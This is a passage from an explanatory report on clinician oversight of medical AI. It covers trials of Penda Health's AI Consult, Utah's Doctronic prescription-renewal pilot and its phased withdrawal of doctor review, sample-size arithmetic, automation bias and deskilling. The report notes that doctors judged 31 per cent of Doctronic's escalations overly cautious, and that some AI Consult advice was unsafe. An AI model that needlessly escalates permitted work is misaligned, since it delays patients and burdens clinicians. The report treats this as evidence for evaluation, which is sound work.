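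Ranking officers by unresolved alerts has a drawback too, because it gives them a reason to accept wrong alerts. In a later trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts. The panel judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel thought their response justified in only 284. Since most of the advice was good, the officers' usual mistake was probably to disregard at least part of it. They still need to be free to refuse advice, though, because some of it was unsafe or inappropriate.

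Agweyu and colleagues also tested whether patients did better, because better notes alone can't show that. They randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) whose officers had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) whose officers did not. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, they estimated fewer failures with the tool. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, so the trial did not demonstrate a benefit.

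NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) describes the tool as safe. The trial raised no safety concern, but it was too small to detect rare harms. The researchers added no incentives to follow the alerts, so their result does not show whether coaching like that in the earlier study would have helped patients.

### What the clinician contributes

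The clinician can examine the patient. AMIE could not listen to a chest or press on an abdomen, and AI Consult works only from what the clinician has typed. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits AI Consult with helping her find a heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. The software may have made her more thorough, but she had to listen to the infant's chest and recognise the sound herself.

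A clinician also knows the context. Advice from early versions of AI Consult required tests that Penda's clinics did not offer and details that officers did not routinely collect. An officer could see at once that such advice was useless there, and Penda changed the tool after hearing from its staff. Context may also explain why the Boston clinicians' plans were more practical than AMIE's, since they could read the patient's record and AMIE could not. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, says that clinicians work out diagnoses from unstructured and incomplete information every day.

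A system that starts from the wrong complaint can easily miss what the patient wants. In Boston, two people had to leave the study during their chats because their concerns differed from the reasons in their charts and were ones the study excluded. One concern was related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. A clinician can change the subject of a visit like this, and can find out whether the patient would accept a treatment before prescribing it. The researchers had told AMIE to leave treatment decisions to the patient's own clinician, so the study provides little evidence of how well AMIE could weigh a patient's preferences.

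The clinician can act at once. The Boston supervisor who suspected an emergency questioned the patient during the same call. Njeri referred the infant to a specialist, who confirmed the defect and started medication. An over-reader in another town is less able to do this, because if she finds disease after the patient has gone home, someone has to reach him and persuade him to come back.

### What the role needs

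The clinician needs time to act as backup before a decision becomes hard to reverse. Penda first considered having AI Consult check a visit when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. In testing, officers had often explained the plan to the patient by then and felt uncomfortable taking it back, so Penda moved the check to the moment when an officer finishes typing in a field. This did not help officers who wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so Penda had to coach them to write during the visit. When heavy use slowed the replies, Penda also rebuilt part of the software and brought the average wait below three seconds. The median consultation in the later Kenyan trial lasted 11 minutes, so a slow warning could easily arrive after the patient had left.

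A hospital also can't assume that clinicians will have time for every check it assigns them. The Boston clinicians were supposed to read AMIE's transcript before seeing the patient, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they reported that they had not had the chance. Staff had been emailing the transcripts because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records system.

Training should cover how the system is likely to fail as well as how to operate it. The Boston supervisors learned the stop criteria and the safety plan for each one, but practised no elaborate new skill. They also put considerable effort into helping patients log in and share their screens. In later interviews, they said they worried about risks including poor judgement of urgency, too much validation of anxious patients and overly long lists of diagnoses. A hospital could use these concerns to train its next group of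 supervisors.

Clinicians need the stop criteria in writing before the first patient arrives. Otherwise each of them has to decide under pressure which worries justify interrupting, and the number of stops can't be compared between cautious and relaxed doctors. The four criteria in Boston were for stopping individual conversations. A hospital also needs a rule for withdrawing the system from all patients, and a supervisor who has watched about fourteen chats, the average in Boston, has seen too few to make that decision alone.

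Finally, the clinician needs information that does not come from the AI. The Boston supervisors saw only the conversation that AMIE conducted. If AMIE had failed to ask about chest pain, a supervisor would have had to notice the omission, which is harder than spotting a false statement. The clinician at the later appointment could examine the patient and start again, but she might already have read AMIE's list of diagnoses. Clinicians who had read the transcript said in 57 per cent of survey responses that it had probably or definitely changed what they did. Some of those changes may have been improvements, though the supervisors warned that an early suggestion could make a doctor fixate on the wrong diagnosis. Because of automation bias, it is safer for a clinician to write down her own opinion before she sees the system's output. An over-reader can do this in seconds by grading the photograph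 first.

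## How many cases should clinicians review before a system acts alone?

Reviewing every decision takes clinicians' time, so a health service that wants to save that time has to decide when to stop. The number of cases to review depends on how rare harmful errors must be before people will accept them, and on how closely the reviewed cases resemble later ones. Utah had to pick a number in 2025, when it agreed to let software renew prescriptions.

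### The Utah agreement

Doctronic is a telehealth company whose AI system chats with patients about their health. In October 2025 it signed a 12-month agreement with two state agencies, which promised not to enforce certain licensing rules against it during the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed text, despite the word "draft" in its heading. The system went live in January 2026.

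The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the medicine. It may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs, including vitamin E and apixaban, which prevents blood clots and can cause serious bleeding.

A patient first proves her identity and photographs the label or the pill bottle. The system checks this against records from Surescripts, a network that shows which medicines pharmacies have dispensed. It asks why she takes the medicine, whether it works, what side effects and allergies she has, what else she takes and whether her health has changed. It then recommends the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

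The agreement reduces the doctors' review in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, renewals go straight to the pharmacy and doctors review every one afterwards.
- From then on, doctors review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. They also analyse escalated cases every quarter and the system's overall performance every year.

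The system must escalate cases that are too complex, contain conflicting information or suggest a problem with the medicine. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist, who can see that an AI system produced the renewal, can send it to a Doctronic doctor. From the second phase on, the pharmacist is the only professional who sees a renewal before the patient takes the medicine.

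The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds for passing. Press accounts also differ from the signed text. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* puts the first phase at 250 renewals for each drug class. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, doctors will check 10 per cent of cases in the second phase.

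The state has since changed the first rule. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the pilot was originally to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the Office still has to approve the move. The new rule is close to JD Supra's version, and it counts prescriptions, whereas the signed text counts patients. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return for a second or third prescription, so 250 prescriptions could come from far fewer than 250 people.

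### The first five months

Utah published results from the first five months in May 2026. Of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and escalated 28.

The first doctor to review each recommended renewal agreed 91 per cent of the time. In the other 9 per cent, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases. Doctors judged 69 per cent of the escalations appropriate and the other 31 per cent overly cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state welcomes the caution and says it is not rushing to reduce it.

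The 97 per cent figure is biased in the AI's favour because the second doctor saw only cases in which the first had hesitated. A second look could therefore raise the figure but never lower it. A fairer test would also send some approved renewals to a second doctor. Both doctors also relied on information the AI had gathered, as did the supervisors who watched AMIE in Boston. Even if the 97 per cent figure is accurate, about 2 of every 100 requests would have gone to the pharmacy without either doctor's support had the AI acted alone.

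Those renewals were not necessarily dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its system and the doctors as posing no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state medical board, adds that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This comparison is sensible because doctors do differ over renewals, though they may all overlook the same thing.

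Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, and the company has an interest in reaching the next phase. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, and neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. The fewer the cases, the less certain the agreement rate. If there had been 200 requests, for example, the AI would have recommended 144 renewals, and an observed agreement of 91 per cent would be compatible with a true rate between about 85 and 95 per cent. The state has started an independent evaluation of the data.

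The pilot moved slowly, and a doctor still had to approve every recommendation in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The 12-month agreement was due to end on 24 October. According to the Office's published answers, it would not renew automatically, and the Office would have to decide whether to continue it. Meanwhile, the wider programme was growing. The state announced three more pilots on 5 October. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) describes these pilots and agreements to test AI tools at Utah's two large health systems.

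### What a run of clean cases can show

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no harmful error. The true error rate may still be above zero, since a fairly rare error can easily fail to turn up in 250 cases. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no error in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible, we set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n.

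Rates above this limit would produce a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time, so we can rule them out with 95 per cent confidence.

| Cases reviewed, no harmful error found | Highest plausible error rate | Chance of missing an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |

The first row applies to the Boston study of AMIE, in which no supervisor had to stop any of the 100 chats. The second applies to Utah's first phase. Reviewing 250 cases without finding a harmful error would not rule out an error rate of 1.2 per cent, which would mean about 120 harmful errors in every 10,000 renewals.

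Adding the second phase lowers the limit to 0.24 per cent, but patients bear more of the risk. Doctors would review those 1,000 renewals only after the pharmacy had received them. At an error rate of 1.2 per cent, 12 of them would be harmful, and some patients would have taken the medicine before a doctor noticed the error.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful error. If they catch only half, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 2.4 per cent even when 250 reviewed cases appear clean. If they catch every error and find one harmful error in 250 cases, the true rate could still be up to about 1.9 per cent.

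A hospital can use the same formula in reverse, dividing 3 by the rate of harmful error it would accept to find how many reviews it needs. If it would accept one error in 100 cases, it needs about 300 reviews with no harmful errors. For one in 1,000 it needs about 3,000, and for one in 10,000 about 30,000. A small programme may never reach 30,000, in which case it has to keep a doctor reviewing cases, exclude the riskiest decisions or find other evidence.

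Doctors who review only a sample of cases find rare errors slowly. Suppose Doctronic reached its third phase and renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month, and doctors reviewed a random 5 per cent, or 50 cases. If one renewal in 1,000 were harmful, they would need about 3,000 reviews, or five years, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one harmful renewal. By then, about 60 patients would have received one. Reviewing 10 per cent would halve both the time and the number of patients affected.

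Doctors could find errors faster by sampling some types of prescription more heavily than others. They might review every apixaban renewal but very few for hay fever tablets, then weight the results to estimate the overall error rate. Complaints and pharmacists' escalations would also reveal some errors that a random sample would miss.

### 250 patients and 192 drugs

Reviewing 250 patients across 192 drugs gives an average of about 1.3 patients per drug. If every drug were prescribed equally often, about 52 would still have no patients in the sample by chance. Real prescribing is uneven, so a few common drugs would take up much of the sample and even more drugs would go unreviewed. Doctors would see about 25 cases of a drug that accounts for one renewal in ten. Even if they found no errors in those cases, the drug's true error rate could plausibly be as high as 11 per cent.

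Counting cases involving different drugs together makes sense only to the extent that the errors have a common cause. If the system misreads dates on labels, cases involving any drug can reveal the fault. But if it fails to account for the danger of a particular heart medicine after a heart attack, only cases involving that medicine can reveal the fault.

The revised rule of 250 prescriptions per group is an improvement. The agreement's drug list has nine classes, so if the state uses these as its groups, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list advances. But the classes mix drugs with very different risks. Low-dose aspirin is in the same class as apixaban, so doctors could review 250 renewals, mostly for aspirin, and learn little about how the system handles apixaban. The original cardiovascular class also combined statins, which lower cholesterol, with flecainide,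 a drug for irregular heartbeat that can cause dangerous heart rhythms. The state has since removed flecainide from the list, along with butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets.

### The medical board asks for a halt

Members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it went live. In a letter of 20 April 2026, they asked the state to suspend it immediately. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to check the dose, side effects and interactions and confirm that the medicine still works. Patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

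State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They promised to require consistent safety before the second phase and said they could change or cancel the pilot at any time. They also offered to review the data with the board, and the two later set up a joint working group.

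The reply is a reasonable defence of the first phase if the doctors review cases carefully. It does not answer the harder question of what evidence would justify ending that review, and the signed agreement contained no numeric standard that officials could cite.

Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered what the system might miss because it lacked patients' full medical records. Surescripts data can show that a pharmacy dispensed a blood pressure tablet, but not that the patient's kidneys have since deteriorated or that a hospital doctor stopped the drug. The Office accepted that such gaps matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats. A reviewing doctor who has only the AI's information has the same gaps, so a high rate of agreement between the doctor and the AI cannot show that the gaps are harmless.

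The Office nevertheless advised against requiring full records. Many patients have no regular doctor whose records Doctronic could fetch. Ordinary renewals often get little individual attention, and pharmacists in most states can already supply an emergency refill using only dispensing records. Refusing a renewal can also harm a patient who then goes without the medicine. The Office recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or book a free telehealth visit, and note the reason if they decline.

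Part of this argument is weak. The Office relied on the drug list already excluding medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the same memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant for metformin, a listed diabetes drug, and proposes blood tests for chlorthalidone, which is also listed.

On 25 June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, wrote to support the board. It argued that agreement rates alone cannot show that the system can safely act independently. It said a proper evaluation would look for clinically important problems that the AI missed, wrong approvals and refusals, and worse results in historically underserved groups. The College also warned that reviewers might trust the AI too much, and it argued that the renewals reviewers had questioned were a reason to keep the reviewers. It urged the board to oppose autonomous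 renewals until independent evidence showed they were safe.

This standard is higher than the one ordinary renewals meet, and if the system does improve access, a long delay keeps patients from that benefit. There is still good reason to ask more of software, because a flaw in it can recur in every similar renewal across the state, while a careless doctor puts only her own patients at risk.

### Counts, pass marks and trials

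A fixed count is easy to audit, but it doesn't depend on what reviewers find. Later Utah agreements add pass marks. In Legion Health's pilot, which covers renewals of psychiatric medicines, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the AI to reach a set rate of agreement with doctors. Nolla Health's system goes beyond renewals and can diagnose mild or moderate acne and prescribe creams and gels for it.

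| Pilot | Condition for ending pre-issuance review | Retrospective review | Long-term sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, as signed | 250 patients, no pass mark | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month |
| Legion Health | More than 98% agreement over 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests, with more than 99% agreement | Random, monthly |
| Nolla Health | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops over hundreds of cases | Weekly | At least 10% a month |

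Doctronic's 91 per cent would fail Legion's test, and so would 97 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two systems handle different drugs and doctors may have judged agreement differently.

Legion's rule allows at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests. A system whose true agreement rate is 97 per cent, below the required standard, would still pass about one time in eight. That may be tolerable, but the rule also gives every disagreement the same weight, so asking for a more recent blood pressure reading counts as much as spotting a dangerous drug interaction.

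Nolla's rule treats the dangerous cases separately. A hard stop is a feature, such as pregnancy, that must prevent the AI from prescribing by itself. Two doctors independently review every prescription at first, and a single missed hard stop blocks the next stage. The strength of this evidence depends on how many patients should have triggered a stop. If only 10 of several hundred patients were pregnant and the system stopped for all 10, it could still plausibly miss up to 26 per cent of pregnant patients. Testers can add evidence by trying the system on many invented pregnant patients before launch, although real patients may describe their situation less clearly.

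A programme can also set its safeguards drug by drug. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office proposed that Doctronic's system ask about bleeding, recent procedures and interacting medicines before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel. A "yes" to any of these questions would send the case to a doctor. The patient would also have to see a doctor at about 90 days, and a doctor would review the case twice a year after that. These safeguards would stay in place no matter how many renewals the system had completed without a problem. August AI, another of the pilots announced in October, plans to begin with the lower-risk drugs on a list of about 148, according to Fox 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

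The eye-screening system IDx-DR reads retinal photographs in primary care and decides whether to refer the patient, with no specialist checking the result. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested it before it went on sale and reported the results in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the system's results with those of an independent reading centre. Among the 819 people they could fully analyse, sensitivity was 87 per cent and specificity 91 per cent, above the targets of 85 and 82.5 per cent they had set in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the system in April 2018.

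The trial could measure missed disease directly because 198 of the 819 people had disease that the system should have found. Harmful prescription renewals should be much rarer. If a trial of 900 renewals found no harmful errors, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.33 per cent. That limit is lower than the one from Utah's first phase, but it is far from proof that such errors are rare. A trial's main advantages over Utah's arrangement are that independent experts decide the right answer and that the developer cannot adjust the targets afterwards.

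IDx-DR's success in a trial did not settle how it would perform elsewhere. In a Dutch evaluation, van der Heijden and colleagues (2018) found that its sensitivity was 91 per cent under one grading scale and 68 per cent under another. In a later randomised trial, Wolf and colleagues (2024) used the system with 164 people aged 8 to 21, although the original authorisation covered only adults. Everyone offered the AI examination completed an eye screening within six months, compared with 22 per cent of those referred to an eye specialist in the usual way. This is strong evidence of better access, but the trial was not designed to measure how much disease the system missed. These studies are now dated as evidence of accuracy, and regulators have since authorised other autonomous retinal systems.

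### When full review should return

When the system, the drugs or the patients change, doctors should resume pre-issuance review for whatever the change affects.

A new model version is the clearest case for restoring full review. The signed Doctronic agreement provides for regular updates and for training the AI on clinical outcomes, but it does not require a return to full review after an update. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals because doctors had found some escalations overly cautious. The tuned system would approve cases that the old one would have sent to a doctor, and the first 250 patients provide little evidence about the safety of those approvals. In commentary described by TechTarget, Stanford health policy researcher Michelle Mello warns that suppliers may make significant changes after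 adoption with less scrutiny than they faced at the start.

Restarting the whole count after every small correction would discourage companies from fixing faults. A company could instead run stored requests through the new version and have doctors read every case where the decision changed. That would be enough for a corrected drug interaction table, but not for new wording in the AI's questions, because stored answers can't show how patients would respond to the new wording. New sources of information also count as a change. If Doctronic begins to retrieve full medical records, as the Utah Office wants, the system could misread an old diagnosis as a current one, an error it could not have made before.

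When the system starts handling a new drug, doctors need to resume full review only for that drug and any others whose handling changed with it. Doctronic hopes eventually to add some injectable medicines, including GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and weight loss. Hundreds of blood pressure tablet renewals without errors would not show whether the system recognises the side effects of these injections.

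New patient groups are easier to overlook because the software and the drug list stay the same. The Utah Office mentions support for several languages among the pilot's possible benefits. If nearly all the reviewed conversations were in English, doctors should still read the first Spanish ones before those renewals go out. The same applies when a service starts accepting much older patients or people with kidney disease.

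Programmes should also return to full review after harm occurs. The Nolla and Expect Fitness pilots must report any severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach to the state within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to checking every decision. Programmes that use sampled review should return to full review even when the harm is less than a severe injury. If doctors find one harmful error in a random 5 per cent sample, the best estimate is that about 20 occurred among all the renewals, including about 19 that they have not seen.

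A company can return to full review only if enough doctors are available. If it renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and reviews 5 per cent of them, it needs doctors for 500 cases a month. Returning to full review would require 20 times as many reviews from the first day. A company without enough doctors for this would have to delay renewals or send patients to their usual clinics, so it should plan for those delays before it reduces review.

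## How often do clinicians catch the system's errors?

Review protects patients only if the reviewing clinician notices harmful errors. Clinicians miss some of them and also reject some correct outputs. A simple model shows when these mistaken rejections outweigh the benefit of the review.

### When review makes results worse

Suppose a system makes a harmful error in 2 per cent of cases, and a clinician checks every output. She catches some of the errors, but she also wrongly overrides 1 per cent of the correct outputs, which leaves those patients with an error of her making. The share of patients who end with an error is then

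2% × (1 − catch rate) + 98% × 1%.

If she catches 80 per cent of the system's errors, this comes to 0.4 + 0.98, or about 1.4 per cent. If she catches 40 per cent, it comes to 1.2 + 0.98, or about 2.2 per cent, and patients would have done better without her review. Review and no review give the same result when she catches 49 per cent.

The clinician's value also depends on how often the system is wrong. In the table, she wrongly overrides 1 per cent of correct outputs, while the system's error rate varies.

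| System's error rate | Patients with an error if nobody reviews | If she catches 40% | If she catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 1.1% |

Even an inattentive reviewer helps when the system is poor. But when the system errs only once in 200 cases, even a reviewer who caught every error would double the number of patients harmed, because her wrong overrides would affect about 1 per cent of patients.

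The model is based on the assumption that a missed error and a wrong override do equal harm, which is often untrue. If a doctor wrongly refuses a prescription renewal, the patient may lose a day and have to make a phone call. If the doctor misses a dangerous drug interaction, the patient may end up in hospital. If a missed error does five times as much harm as a wrong override, review is worthwhile at any catch rate above about 10 per cent. Another assumption is that clinicians who reject a wrong output always replace it with the right one, which they may not do.

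Wrong overrides are also a practical concern. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems working alone can outperform people who have access to the same systems. This suggests that some doctors discard good advice, although the article notes that such tasks leave out much of what doctors do.

### Doctors given wrong advice

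In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested how readily doctors accept errors by planting some in ChatGPT's recommendations. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots), including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult the recommendations, which came from ChatGPT running GPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

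Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the physicians' reasoning. The average score was 84.9 per cent for physicians given sound recommendations and 73.3 per cent for those given flawed ones. Their leading diagnoses were right in 90.5 and 76.1 per cent of cases respectively. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the physicians given flawed advice were right in only about 62 per cent of the cases that contained an error.

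Some physicians never looked at the advice, so that figure is not quite a catch rate. The trial also had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from missing out on good advice rather than from following bad advice.

An older experiment gives lower figures. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard grade of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product had made the suggestions, but the system was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

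| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If we treat the right-hand column as a rough catch rate, even the very experienced radiologists fall below the 49 per cent a reviewer needs to break even in the model. The comparison is loose because a wrong category does not always harm the patient and few hospitals would use a system wrong in 30 per cent of cases.

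Experience also protected readers in more recent work. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) describes nine readers who examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), including some scans with false AI markings. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the markings, but in only 7 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. Training level also had a strong protective effect among the 20 radiology residents in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), though they worked from written descriptions instead of images. Both studies are small, but they give a hospital reason to assign senior staff to review first, even though junior staff are cheaper and easier to schedule.

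Giving clinicians explanations of the system's predictions has not solved the problem of missed errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a 2023 study in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians predictions from systematically biased models. The predictions lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from its baseline to 61.7 per cent. Adding explanations raised it to 63.9 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. A later review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, finds that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

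Doctors may be less easily swayed by a system in ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers could hardly tell notes by specialists who had the chatbot's help from notes by specialists who did not, so the specialists had probably not copied its assessments. The comparison is weak evidence of whether they would have caught a serious error. The clinical officers at Penda Health relied on their system too little and often disregarded sound advice. A hospital therefore has to measure its own catch rate rather than use one from somebody else's experiment.

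### Why the catch rate tends to fall

Few experiments follow the same reviewers for months, so the evidence that they miss more errors over time is mostly indirect. Part of that evidence is how rarely errors appear. At an error rate of 2 per cent, a reviewer sees 49 correct outputs for every wrong one and has a 13 per cent chance of seeing no errors in her next 100 cases.

People tend to miss more of what they rarely see. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists working without AI read a set of mammograms containing far more cancers than usual. They had markedly higher sensitivity and markedly lower specificity than the original screening assessments. They may have looked harder, or flagged more readily, because they kept finding cancers. AI errors are also rare, and a reviewer who has not seen one for weeks has little reason to expect one in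 the next case.

Workload makes this worse. In the same study, AI support reduced the average time for double-reading an examination from 21 seconds to 13, while sensitivity fell by 7 per cent and specificity rose by 28 per cent. A manager who notices the shorter reading times may schedule more cases, which uses up the time clinicians could have spent checking. In an interview with Michigan Law, the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price says that many clinicians do not have time to double-check.

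Growing trust is partly reasonable, because each correct output is evidence that the system works. A reviewer who approves everything from a system with a 2 per cent error rate will be right 98 per cent of the time. If nobody tells her about the errors, careful checking will seem to her a waste of effort. The radiologists in Dratsch's study had seen only ten correct suggestions before the wrong ones began.

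Fluent text may also make readers less cautious. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026) reports interviews with trainee general practitioners in Germany. Most insisted that the decision remained theirs, but some described plausible, well-written answers as persuasive, and three recalled cases in which an answer had nearly influenced them too strongly. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that generative models increase automation bias but found no study that tested this directly.

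*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* makes a related point with better support, which is that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. A radiologist can compare a marked spot with the image in seconds. A doctor checking a two-page summary of a patient's history has to find each claim in the record and then look for what the summary left out.

### Loss of skill

A clinician who works with AI for long enough might also become worse at the task itself, and so miss errors even when paying attention. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors called endoscopists look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

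Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using polyp-detecting software in late 2021. The software switched on or off automatically by date as part of a randomised trial, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, with a plausible range for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

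The comparison between the two periods was observational, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, and a busier schedule might have shortened that time.

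Even with the software switched on, the detection rate was 25.3 per cent, lower than before the software was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may look effective in trials partly because doctors have got worse without it. A busier clinic or a different mix of patients could produce the same pattern. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and doctors found almost the same average number of them per examination in the two periods.

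Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on the software become less motivated and less focused when it is off. If so, the endoscopists had picked up a bad habit, which they could probably correct faster than they could relearn a lost skill. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025) suspect that endoscopists wait for the software's markings instead of searching systematically. They recommend regular sessions without AI for trainees.

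van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter under the study's own title, distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere, for example to exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this harmless as long as doctors can still work when the tool is missing or wrong. Hospitals should therefore schedule periods with the AI off and audit performance with and without it separately. The Polish researchers replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis and that better trials must now test it.

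Later results are more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The team counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

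| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The data are consistent with a modest decline among the experienced endoscopists, but a decline as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely. The inexperienced group did better with the software but kept almost none of the gain when the analysis accounted for which members had performed the examinations. That result is less certain because some members performed only a few examinations in the last phase.

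*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) also found no decline at a Japanese hospital. It covered 4,712 patients seen over three years, half of them in rooms with the software. In the rooms without it, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved and the others stayed about the same. The doctors moved between the two kinds of room throughout, so none of them relied on the software every day for a long period. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the same team warns that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, population and method to allow a firm conclusion.

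A hospital can respond to this uncertainty cheaply by measuring clinicians' unaided performance before introducing the system and again a few months later. The Polish result would be much easier to interpret if the centres had recorded inspection times from the start.

### The case against relying on clinicians

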